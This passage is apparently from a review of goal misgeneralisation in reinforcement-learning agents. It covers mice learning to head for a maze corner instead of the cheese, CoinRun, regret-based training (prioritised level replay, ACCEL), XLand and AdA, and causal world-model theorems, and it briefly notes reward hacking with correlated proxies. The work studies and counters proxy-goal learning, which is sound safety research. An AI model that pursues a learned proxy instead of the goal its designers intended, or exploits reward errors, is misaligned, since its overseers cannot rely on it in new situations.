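The colour channels are a more plausible explanation. A red line on a black background disappears from the green channel, so a change of colour can make an object invisible to an agent that relies on that channel. On a light background, red and blue crosses look like the same dark cross in the green channel, so an agent that relies on it can use only shape. Brown and Young's black goals could stand out only against a lighter floor, so this effect may have favoured shape in their mazes.

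The result also depends on which colours and shapes compete. The saliency matrix gives each feature a strength, which is roughly how quickly the model learns to value it.

| Feature | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus sign | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Red and blue are both stronger than the diamond, so if Brown and Young had used only red and blue diamonds, they might well have reported a preference for colour. Black, which was hard to tell from the walls, also lowered the average for colour. Without black, the average strength is 4.7 for colours and 6.2 for shapes, so shape still leads, but by less.

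These explanations are compatible, and the experiments also differed in their networks, backgrounds and length of training. Training separate copies of Brown and Young's network on a yellow line, some with a black floor and some with a white one, would help to separate the effect of the channels from the other differences. Each floor would need many seeds, since any two agents could differ by chance.

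## Choosing training mazes by regret

A designer has little control over how the random seed and the network's inductive bias affect an agent's goal, but can choose the training levels. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels helped a great deal, but this required knowing which cue to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to find useful levels automatically, by training the agent on levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible return.

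### Average return and largest regret

The regret G of a policy π in a level θ (theta) is the best return that any policy could get there minus the return that π gets:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Regret is the difference between the best expected return possible in a level and the expected return of the agent's policy. A policy that averages 0.2 in a level where 0.9 is possible has a regret of 0.7. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains why regret is useful for choosing training levels. It is low in levels that are too easy, because the agent already succeeds, and in unsolvable levels, because even the best policy fails. It is high in levels where the agent could succeed but doesn't, such as a maze where the mouse walks to an empty corner although it could have reached the cheese.

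Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax expected regret instead selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) traces this approach to Leonard Savage's 1951 work.

The two objectives can favour different policies. The table applies both to the numbers from the 5 by 5 maze, with cheese as the target. The cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, and the policy that looks for it gets lost 3% of the time.

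| Policy | Regret with cheese in the corner | Regret with cheese elsewhere | Average regret in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, sometimes gets lost | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The corner policy has the higher average return, but the cheese policy has by far the smaller largest regret.

### Two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. In their setup, distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels. In each distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal. In all other levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Because training rarely finds an exact optimum, the theorems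 allow a shortfall of ε.

Theorem 1 concerns average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and for which:

V(π; training) ≥ best possible V(training) − ε

V(π; deployment) < best possible V(deployment) − βC

The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy in every level, and in distinguishing levels it does so in a way that sacrifices the intended goal. It loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. If α is 1%, β is 90% and C is 0.8, the average loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 in deployment.

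Because this theorem doesn't account for inductive bias, it shows only that ordinary training could accept such a policy. Elliott and colleagues saw an agent in a small gridworld learn to go to the corner before it learned to go to the cheese, which gives some reason to expect that training will find such a policy.

Theorem 2 concerns regret. It assumes an adversary, a program that can choose any distribution over the possible levels and picks the one where the policy's expected regret is highest. Every policy π whose regret against this adversary is within ε of the lowest achievable value satisfies:

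V(π; deployment) ≥ best possible V(deployment) − ε

This holds because the agent can see the whole level, so a single policy could in principle play every level perfectly. That policy would have zero regret whatever the adversary chose, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels, including the deployment distribution. A policy that ignores the cheese cannot meet this condition, because the adversary could choose mazes that all have the cheese away from the corner.

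The proof does not use the proxy goal, so nobody needs to identify it in advance. The guarantee also covers every other shift within the set of possible levels. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best return under every possible distribution must be an approximate solution to the regret problem. If the adversary falls short of the highest regret by up to η (eta), the guarantee weakens only to ε + η.

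An adversary that minimised the agent's return would not work as well, because it could choose impossible mazes. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in their corner maze, the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the adversary's stored levels under most training distributions, compared with 18% of levels from the ordinary generator. Agents trained this way did badly even with the cheese in its usual place.

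### Three environments with proxy goals

The researchers built three environments based on those of Langosco and colleagues. Each maze is 13 by 13 squares, with walls placed at random, and the mouse has up to 128 moves. The agent receives the whole maze as a set of yes-or-no grids, one for each kind of object, instead of a picture.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels |
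|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Cheese on a Dish, reaching either object ends the episode. The researchers gave the agent six identical grids showing the dish and one showing the cheese, to make the dish easier to learn.

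Keys and Chests has a different kind of proxy, because collecting keys is part of the intended task. In the original 2022 experiment, the agents that hoarded keys had a much lower average return when keys were plentiful than they did in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to value keys partly because picking up a key happens more often than opening a chest.

In the 2025 version, collecting unnecessary keys delays the reward, but the delay alone reduces its value only slightly. Each move multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.999, so opening a chest 40 moves late reduces its value by about 4%. A mouse that hoards keys therefore loses a lot of reward only if it runs out of time before opening the chests.

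### Replaying and editing mazes

Domain randomisation, the ordinary method in these experiments, draws a new batch of mazes from the training distribution each round, lets the agent play them, updates the policy with PPO and discards the mazes. The researchers ran 256 copies of the environment in parallel for 128 steps per round. In the two cheese environments, training lasted 200 million steps, or about 6,100 rounds, which comes to about 1.6 million mazes at one maze per copy per round. If one in 10,000 is a distinguishing maze, the agent trains on about 160 of them, each for a single round.

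In regret-based unsupervised environment design, an adversary keeps adjusting the training levels to raise the agent's regret. The researchers used two methods of this kind.

The study's version of prioritised level replay keeps a store of 4,096 mazes. In about two thirds of the rounds, it draws new mazes from the training distribution and runs the current policy in them to estimate the policy's regret, without updating the policy. The mazes with the highest estimates stay in the store. In the remaining rounds, it draws mazes from the store, mostly those with high regret, trains the agent on them and updates the estimates. The agent can therefore train on a rare maze many times instead of once, and the maze drops out of the store when the agent has learned to handle it.

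After each training round, ACCEL also makes 12 random edits to the mazes the agent has just played, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. It estimates the agent's regret in the edited mazes and stores those with high estimates. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese relative to the corner or the dish, and never changed the number of keys or chests, so they could not turn a usual maze into a distinguishing one. They could still produce many similar mazes from a single distinguishing maze.

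All the methods trained the policy on the same number of steps, but the regret-based runs took about twice as long because they also had to evaluate mazes.

Both regret-based methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each maze. The researchers compared two:

- The max-latest estimate uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that maze, and subtracts its current average return.
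- The oracle-latest estimate subtracts the same average from the true maximum. In the cheese mazes, a program finds the shortest path. In Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting three keys and opening three chests.

The oracle shows what a very good estimator could achieve, but for most realistic tasks nobody has a program that can compute the best possible return.

### How rare distinguishing levels can be

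Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels.

Domain randomisation led to goal misgeneralisation in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until the share reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, a share of about 1% was enough to prevent it.

The agents still did well in the usual levels, and in distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, so these were not capability failures. In Keys and Chests, the researchers used the average number of keys the mouse was carrying as a sign of hoarding, and this number followed the same pattern.

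In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the training distribution, and some worked at much lower shares. The best combination, ACCEL with the oracle, was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, even at one level in 100,000. Replay with the max-latest estimate was the least robust of the regret-based methods. As the theory predicts, the adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the training distribution, except with the max-latest estimate in Keys and Chests.

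Unlike the idealised adversary in the theorem, these methods depend on how often useful levels turn up. As distinguishing levels became rarer in the training distribution, they also became rarer among the levels the adversary chose. Every method except ACCEL with the oracle failed when the share of distinguishing levels fell below some nonzero threshold.

Training for longer is a simpler way to give an agent more experience of rare levels. The researchers extended domain randomisation in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralising. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million. These results come from only three runs per setting.

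The result for domain randomisation also depended on how many grids in the agent's observation showed the dish. With one grid, all the methods were fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. Adding copies of that grid made domain randomisation much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The copies added no information and did not change the reward, so this is direct evidence that a more prominent proxy needs more contrary examples. The 1% threshold therefore partly reflects the choice of six grids.

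In another experiment, the distinguishing levels had the cheese only in a square region near the corner. Domain randomisation did badly on the full test for every region size. The regret-based methods sometimes produced agents that found the cheese anywhere in the maze, so the training levels didn't always have to cover every position.

An agent can do well on average and still fail when the cheese is in certain places. The researchers tested one agent from each training configuration with the cheese in 122 different squares of the same maze. Agents trained with better methods or a larger share of distinguishing levels generally succeeded in more squares. But some agents that did well in most places had blind spots where they did poorly. These agents had not fully solved the regret problem, since an ideal adversary would have put the cheese in those squares.

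### Why estimated regret failed in Keys and Chests

ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests when it used the max-latest estimate. This estimate compares the agent with its own best result, so an agent that makes the same mistake every time appears to have no regret. Suppose a maze has three chests within reach, but the mouse spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one in every attempt. Its true regret is about 2, but its estimated regret is 0, so the adversary discards a maze that it should have kept.

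In a cheese maze, a mouse can reach the cheese by accident, and one success is enough to raise the estimate. Opening all three chests by chance is much less likely, especially when chests are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's editing worsened the problem by giving the adversary more freedom to follow the wrong estimates.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem. Its mazes contain a key and a locked door, but few randomly generated mazes require the agent to use the key. Regret estimates based on the agent's best return so far tend to miss these mazes, because the agent has rarely or never done well in them. Another common estimate gives high scores to mazes where the agent does better than its critic predicted, which is also unlikely in a hard maze.

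Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, takes the highest value that the critic estimated during part of an attempt, including rewards collected on the way, and subtracts what the agent went on to achieve. A large difference suggests that the agent missed a good opportunity. An overoptimistic critic could give high scores to impossible mazes, so the method also assigns zero to any maze the agent has never solved.

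In the 13 by 13 mazes with keys, replay did extremely poorly with both older estimates but was the best of the existing methods with the new one. Mead and colleagues also trained a generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it, which did even better. Its lead grew in 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 mazes, where random generation seldom produces useful mazes. But training with the generator took about four times as long as with replay or ACCEL.

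These experiments measured whether agents could solve hard mazes, not whether they had learned a proxy goal. The new estimate might detect some proxies. If a critic gives a high value to the corner, as the CoinRun critic did to the end wall, the lack of a reward there would count as a shortfall. But a maze still scores zero if the mouse has never found the cheese in it. The rule that excludes impossible mazes could therefore also exclude the mazes that most clearly distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one.

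Another method, sampling for learnability, has the same weakness. It favours levels with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This value is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails, so the method would skip a maze in which the mouse always ignores the cheese.

### A generator that never moves the cheese

Replay can only reuse mazes that the generator has produced, so if the generator always puts the cheese in the corner, every stored maze has it there too. Friedl and colleagues prove a more general limit. They consider two goals that have the same best policies in every training situation but differ greatly in some other situation. A training method that may return any capable agent that does best in training could then return one that misgeneralises.

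Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels, but not that anyone knows which levels these are. They argue that simulators and learned models of environments can already produce a very wide range of situations.

Tests of different edits in ACCEL show how much the method depends on this assumption. In one variant, an edited maze had the same small chance of being distinguishing as a new maze from the training distribution. This variant did worse than the main version because editing a distinguishing maze usually moved the cheese back to the corner. Another variant, whose edits could put the cheese anywhere, filled its store with distinguishing mazes even when the original training distribution contained none, and it prevented goal misgeneralisation.

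That success required the designer to let edits change the cheese's position, but not to suspect that the mouse would learn to go to the corner. In a maze this is easy, since there are only a few kinds of object to move. The icy T-maze is harder, because the spurious cue there came from the agent's own habits. An adversary that could add ice might find that cue, but one that could only move the goals might not.

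### Wrong rewards and hidden information

The method also needs a correct reward in the levels it selects. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for reaching the corner whenever the cheese is elsewhere. A mouse that goes to the cheese would then appear to have high regret in those mazes, so the adversary would choose them more often, and training would teach the mouse to ignore the cheese. Choosing levels by regret can therefore amplify a rare error in the reward as well as a rare correct signal.

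Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in unusual levels. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes a related extension for future work, in which the adversary varies how closely the available reward correlates with the true one and training minimises the largest resulting regret. The main difficulty is estimating how often a policy visits each situation.

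The guarantee is also weaker when the agent cannot see the whole level. For example, two mazes might look identical but have cheese hidden on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the mouse might only have time to check one side. Whatever the mouse does, its regret is at least 0.5 in one of them. Minimising the largest regret then gives no reason to reduce regret below 0.5 anywhere else. A mouse could ignore visible cheese 40% of the time in all the other mazes and still satisfy the objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to an existing refinement that also ranks policies whose largest regrets are equal.

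When no single choice is best in every scenario, low regret also doesn't guarantee protection against the worst outcome. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* points out that a choice that minimises the largest regret can do worse in the worst scenario than a simple choice that ignores the uncertainty.

An agent with a small regret can still do harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing an agent with the best possible policy does not show whether it did more harm than good. They propose first comparing it with the outcome without any agent. In the cheese maze, a mouse that goes to the wrong corner earns 0, the same as if nobody had deployed it. In a task where doing nothing would earn 0.95 out of 1, an agent with a regret of 0.1 would earn only 0.9, which is worse than having no agent.

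### Feedback from a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, by Nait El Barj and Sautory, offers a way to train an agent when the reward for unusual levels is unavailable. They first placed the cheese in Procgen mazes within a region in the top right corner, using ten region sizes. After 50 million training steps, they gave the language model GPT-4 Turbo a text version of some of the agent's mazes and paths, and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's answer included the agent's inability to tell the cheese from its location. The answers also listed other possible problems, such as larger mazes, which the researchers set aside.

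Following GPT-4's suggestion, the researchers ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and recorded 158 attempts. GPT-4 then compared 1,800 pairs of attempts and chose the better one in each. It tended to choose the attempt shown second, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They used these choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts which behaviour GPT-4 would choose. The agent then trained for another 25 million steps in the original mazes, with the reward model in place of the game's reward.

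For seven of the ten region sizes, this agent did better than one trained with the ordinary reward throughout when the cheese was placed randomly in the maze. The improvement was largest with a 4 by 4 region. When the cheese was always in the same square, there was no improvement, because a reward model that penalises ignoring the cheese has nothing to penalise in those mazes. With large regions, the ordinary agent already generalised fairly well. For regions smaller than 4 by 4, giving equal weight to the game's reward and the reward model removed the benefit.

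GPT-4 solved only 10% of 50 mazes, even though none needed more than three moves. When given a path, however, it judged correctly in 77% of cases whether the path reached the cheese. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because half of the paths reached it. GPT-4 was a weak supervisor but still provided a useful signal, and current language models are far more capable.

The method still needs distinguishing levels, since GPT-4 compared attempts from mazes with the cheese in random places. If the correct reward had been available there, training the agent directly in those mazes would have been simpler. The language model replaces the reward, so the method is most useful where designers can produce unusual situations but cannot reliably score the agent's behavior in them.

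### Asking an expert during deployment

If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, the agent may have to ask for help when it first encounters one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention this alternative, citing Trinh and colleagues. It requires no special training levels, but an expert has to be available, and the agent has to ask before it makes a mistake.

The CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues tested mostly asked for help too late. It asked based on how uncertain it was about its next action, but an agent with the wrong goal can be quite certain about that. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner may choose its route just as confidently wherever the cheese is.

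Regret-based training deals with this mistake earlier, because the low return reveals it even when the agent is confident. An expert can help with situations nobody thought to generate, but only if something other than the agent's confidence triggers the request for help.

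## Agents trained across very many generated worlds

Choosing levels by regret works only if the generator can produce levels where the spurious cue fails. A designer who cannot guess the cue could instead vary as much of the environment as possible, hoping that the cue fails in some of the variations. DeepMind tried this on a large scale in two projects, published in 2021 and 2023.

### XLand

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional playground. Each task combines a world, a game and up to two other players. The world is a landscape of tiles and ramps at different heights, with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. The game gives every player a goal made of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while staying out of an opponent's sight. The agent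 sees the world from its own position and receives a description of its goal. It earns 1 point for each step in which it meets the goal, up to 900 points in a two-minute episode.

Worlds of 9 by 9 tiles allow more than 10¹⁶ landscapes, and the relations allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent at any given moment, so the researchers filtered them. They ran the agent ten times on each candidate task and did the same with a program that acts at random. They kept a task only if the agent rarely scored high, the agent reliably beat the random program, and the random program did badly. Performance fell by about 65% when they removed the filter.

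The test set contained 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each with seven different sets of co-players, or 11,746 tasks in all. The researchers kept these tasks out of training, along with 42 hand-designed tasks, including hide and seek and capture the flag.

Without further training, the final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks. The rest were impossible even for a human, for example because the agent had to make an opponent hold an object. Reward on a single step out of 900 was enough to count, so the researchers also compared the agent's scores with a reference based on the best results of earlier agents. The agent's median score was 112% of the reference, and in 90% of the tasks it scored at least 82% of the reference. In the hand-designed tasks, it averaged 585 points out of a possible 900.

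### What every XLand world had in common

In one hand-designed task, the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach the target. It fell in and could not get out. The agent could escape from every place in its training worlds, so dropping to a lower level had meant at most a detour. Stooke and colleagues suggest that their agents assume they cannot get trapped.

Other constant features of training caused less trouble. In training, there was always a ramp when the agent needed to reach a higher floor. In a test world without one, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze it in place with a gadget and walked up. This may have been partly luck, because the agent failed in tasks that required several ramps. The goal had also never changed during a training episode. When the researchers changed it partway through each of 500 test tasks, the agent did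 almost as well as if it had started afresh.

The difference may lie in what the agent had to pay attention to during training. The goal varied from task to task and was part of every observation, so the agent could handle a change of goal by acting on the current description. But training gave it no reason to check for a way out before jumping down.

The filter could have hidden this problem even if the generator had produced chasms. An agent that always fell in would have done no better than the random program, so the filter would have rejected the task. Sampling for learnability has the same weakness.

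Some failures took little further training to correct. In one task, the agent had to lead another player, who was following it, onto a particular floor. It never managed this at first, but after 100 million more training steps, which took about half an hour, it succeeded consistently in an easy version of the task.

### Learning the rules of a new task

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added hidden rules to XLand. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent, AdA, made several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and kept its memory between them, so it could discover the rules in the first attempts and use them in later ones without any change to its weights.

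The researchers combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make a pool of 25 billion tasks, then trained the single-player agent for 100 billion steps. Each attempt took at least 75 steps, so the agent made at most 1.3 billion attempts, enough to try only about 5% of the pool. The researchers selected tasks using a version of prioritised level replay, and agents trained this way did much better than those trained on tasks chosen uniformly at random.

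AdA improved with more attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks from the training distribution. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved at a similar rate to 19 human players. Agents trained on a smaller pool of 200 million tasks scored lower on unseen tasks, and the difference was greatest among the tasks where agents did worst.

AdA failed at one task that the human players could solve. It had to bring two objects together, but both would vanish if it touched them, so it needed to push them with a third object. Such situations were extremely rare in training, and watching a human demonstration did not help.

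Another result suggests that AdA had learned a spurious preference. Two tasks used the same world, with a black cube on the left and a yellow cube on the right. AdA did worse in its first attempts when the goal was the yellow cube. Bauer and colleagues suspect a bias towards either black cubes or objects on the left. The two tasks can't show which, because the goal's colour and side changed together, but swapping the cubes would. AdA overcame the bias after a single demonstration, so its memory of the current task could override a habit from training.

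### Random machines in two dimensions

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) used a more varied set of physical problems. In every level, the agent must make a green shape touch a blue one without letting the green shape touch a red one, using whatever motors and thrusters the level contains. The generator combines circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, so a level might contain a car, a walking robot or something like a pinball machine.

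The researchers trained agents for 5 billion steps on random levels and tested them on 74 levels designed by hand. The agents solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones. Progress on the large levels was slow and uneven, probably in part because large random levels are more often unsolvable. The tests provide little evidence about shifts outside the training distribution, since the generator could in principle have produced any of the 74 levels.

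Training used a method called sampling for learnability. In preliminary runs, prioritised level replay and ACCEL, the two regret-based methods that had helped in the cheese mazes, did no better than ordinary domain randomisation, so their success in small mazes may not carry over to much more varied environments.

To check whether the agent was steering towards the target, Matthews and colleagues put the blue shape out of reach at the top of the level and varied its horizontal position. The best the agent could do was move directly underneath it. The agent did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven shape, less well with a snake, and only weakly with randomly assembled shapes.

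In 2 of the 74 levels, broad training succeeded where training on the test level itself failed. In one of them, a car has to back away from the target to build up enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps, because moving away reduced its reward. The general agent solved the level about 5% of the time without practice, and reliably after some further training.

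### Worlds that a learned model generates

A generative model can also produce the training world. The model learns from recordings how a game responds to each action, and the agent then practises inside this simulation. *Imagined Autocurricula* did this with Procgen levels. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained an agent called Dreamer 4 inside a learned simulation of the video game Minecraft. The agent did not practise in the real game but still collected diamonds there in some attempts, though fewer than 1%. Collecting diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

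Such simulations could provide many more situations than a hand-written generator, but they also reproduce regularities in the recordings. A model trained on ordinary CoinRun levels would probably keep putting the coin at the end. Errors in the simulation would also be a new kind of spurious cue, which an agent could learn to exploit.

### Keeping a maze in memory

Li and Liu's recurrent maze agent is a simpler example than AdA of learning to explore. Each cell of its 10 by 10 mazes, apart from the start and the goal, had about a 30% chance of being blocked. Training discarded the mazes after every round, so storing a route in the network's weights had no lasting benefit. The weights could instead hold a general way of exploring, while the agent's memory, a list of 128 numbers that changed at every step, held information about the current maze.

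The score encouraged this division because it depended only on the agent's last successful trip. If three trips took 60, 25 and 14 moves, only the 14-move trip counted. Early detours therefore did not lower the score if they helped the agent find a shorter route later. In unseen mazes, the last trip's efficiency averaged 0.92, where 1 means the shortest possible path.

Li and Liu then looked for the agent's route in its memory. They turned each path into a small grey image that was brightest along the path, to compare routes of different lengths. They used canonical correlation analysis to find combinations of memory values that varied together with combinations of pixels. The ten strongest pairs all had correlations above 0.8. In a comparison network whose memory was mostly random, only the first few pairs were strongly correlated. The trained agent's memory therefore contained fairly detailed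 information about the shape of its route.

To test whether the agent used this information, they inserted memory values associated with the best route.

| Memory inserted | Typical number of steps before the agent settled on a route |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| All values for the best route | 50 |
| Route-related values, with the rest randomised | 50 |
| All other values, with the route-related ones randomised | 250 |

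The route-related values were enough to make the agent behave as if it had already explored the maze. Li and Liu report that disturbing these values harmed performance, but this is weaker evidence because, in the distributions they show, randomising the values only returned the agent to its usual speed.

Li and Liu describe the result as a world model, but remembering one good route would also explain much of this evidence. Blocking that route after the agent had explored the maze would help distinguish the two. An agent with a world model should switch to another corridor it had already seen, while one that remembered only the route would have to search again.

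### What a robust agent must have learned

An agent's success can also reveal what it knows. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent with low regret under a wide enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, which describes which variables affect which others and how strongly.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind a left or a right door, and a lamp is lit above the correct door 90% of the time. The agent sees the lamps and either opens a door, earning 1 if it finds the prize, or takes a guaranteed reward of 0.6. The lamp and the prize could be linked because a sensor detects the prize and switches on a lamp, or because somebody sees which lamp is lit and puts the prize there. Following the lamp earns an average of 0.9 in both cases, until an experimenter starts switching the lamps at random.

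| Cause of the original link | Follow the lamp after the change | Take the certain reward |
|---|---|---|
| The prize determines the lamp | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The lamp determines the prize | 0.9 | 0.6 |

An agent that knows about the change and makes the best choice must take the certain reward in the first case and follow the lamp in the second. Its choice reveals the direction of cause and effect, which the earlier data could not do. Richens and Everitt use the agent's choices under many such shifts to reconstruct the causal model. If its choices are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate.

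The theorem has demanding conditions. The shifts must include changes to each variable that affects the reward, and mixtures of such changes. The agent may use a different policy for each shift, so it needs information about what has changed. The best decision must also depend on the environment, because if one action were always best, the agent would need no model.

Finally, the agent's decision must not affect the other variables that determine its reward. This excludes ordinary mazes, where every move changes the agent's position. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper that, according to its title, reaches the same result "even under mediation", meaning when actions affect the reward through other variables.

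Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for tasks with several steps. Their environments have a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully. The rules stay fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals consisting of up to n sub-goals. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine the probability P of any transition between states to within:

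√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.03 when n is 401. Agents that can reach more complicated goals must therefore have more accurate information about their environment.

The proof extracts this information from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a move succeeds 70% of the time, and the agent can aim for either "at most k successes" or "more than k successes" in 100 tries. An ideal agent chooses "more than k" when k is 69 or lower and "at most k" when k is 70 or higher, so the value of k at which it switches reveals the probability. The argument does not apply to agents that can only handle goals one step ahead, which may not need such a model.

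Both theorems show that the network's choices contain the information in the model, but not that the network stores the model in an easily found form. They also assume an agent that already does well and do not show that broad training will produce one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) calls results about what capable agents must have "selection theorems".

A good model also does not guarantee that an agent will pursue the intended goal. The mouse that always goes to the top right corner could know perfectly how its moves change its position, and use that knowledge to reach an empty corner. The 2024 theorem does not apply to this mouse because it has high regret when the cheese moves, and the 2025 theorem does not apply because the mouse does not pursue the many different goals that the theorem requires.

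### Building causes into training

Causal reinforcement learning tries to make agents distinguish real causes from correlations. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from December 2025, explains the problem with a hidden factor u that influences both the action a and the reward R in a state s. The average reward that follows an observed action can then differ from the average reward after somebody deliberately sets the action, written do(a):

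E[R | s, a] = sum over u of E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = sum over u of E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s)

The survey's example is a doctor who gives aggressive treatment mainly to severely ill patients. Suppose half the patients are severely ill and the other half mildly ill, and the doctor treats 90% of the severely ill and 10% of the mildly ill. The treatment raises the recovery rate from 20% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. In the records, 45% of treated patients recover and 74% of untreated ones do. Yet 65% of all patients would recover if everyone were treated, and only 50% if no one were.

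An agent that learns from such records could wrongly avoid the treatment. An agent that tries actions for itself can avoid this error if its choices do not depend on the hidden factor. But trying different actions does not move the exit in a maze, so it cannot remove a correlation that the generator builds into every level.

The survey's controlled shortcut experiment used the pole-balancing task with eight spurious inputs. It compared ordinary PPO with CausalPPO, a version that ignores those inputs by design, under three variants of the task's physics. CausalPPO reduced the performance gap by 99.8% to 100%.

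The comparison is evidence that the spurious inputs caused the gap. It doesn't show that an algorithm can discover which inputs are spurious, because the designers had supplied that information.

### Variety in the wrong place

An agent can train on a very large number of levels and still learn a spurious cue if the cue holds in all of them. Suppose a generator varies 20 yes-or-no features of a maze, such as whether a particular wall is present, but always puts the exit in the top right corner. It can produce about a million mazes, and in every one an agent that heads for the corner does as well as one that heads for the exit. Varying another wall would double the number of mazes without changing this. Combining 40 wall layouts with 25 exit positions gives only 1,000 mazes, but heading for the corner no longer reliably leads to the exit in any layout. An agent might still memorise so few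 mazes, but that is a separate problem.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun. The coin was at the end of every level, so the agents did not learn to look for it.

Large totals can also exaggerate how often an agent encounters a rare feature. If one in 10,000 of AdA's worlds had contained a chasm with no way out, the pool would have included 2.5 million tasks with such a chasm, but they would have used only five worlds, each combined with 500,000 games.

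XLand varied the features that matter most for the cheese maze. Different games could make different objects the target in the same world, so no fixed place or colour reliably predicted reward across tasks. This variation is a better reason to expect its agents to pursue the stated goal than the number of tasks alone. Agents could still learn cues that they create through their own habits, as in the icy T-maze, because these cues depend on where the agent goes as well as on what the generator varies.

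Some regularities come from the rules that keep generated levels playable. XLand's generator connected its tiles so that players could move around, which helps explain why its agents never had to avoid a trap. Li and Liu discarded every maze whose open cells were not all connected, so their agent never had to recognise an unreachable goal. Removing these rules would expose agents to traps and unreachable goals, but it would also produce many levels in which no policy can earn a reward.

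## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

The maze and game agents started training with random weights, so everything they learned about exits or coins came from their training levels. An agent built on a large language model starts with a network already trained to predict a huge amount of text. It can usually tell a maths problem from a history question before reinforcement learning begins. Experiments from 2026 show that, despite this prior knowledge, such an agent can learn spurious cues from only a thousand training questions.

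### How a language model learns from reward

For these agents, the observation and the action are both text. The observation contains the task and everything that has happened so far. If the model writes a search query in the right format, a surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the observation. At the end, the agent often receives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

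A common training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which resembles PPO but has no critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares the attempts with one another. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, give the advantage of each attempt as:

(reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

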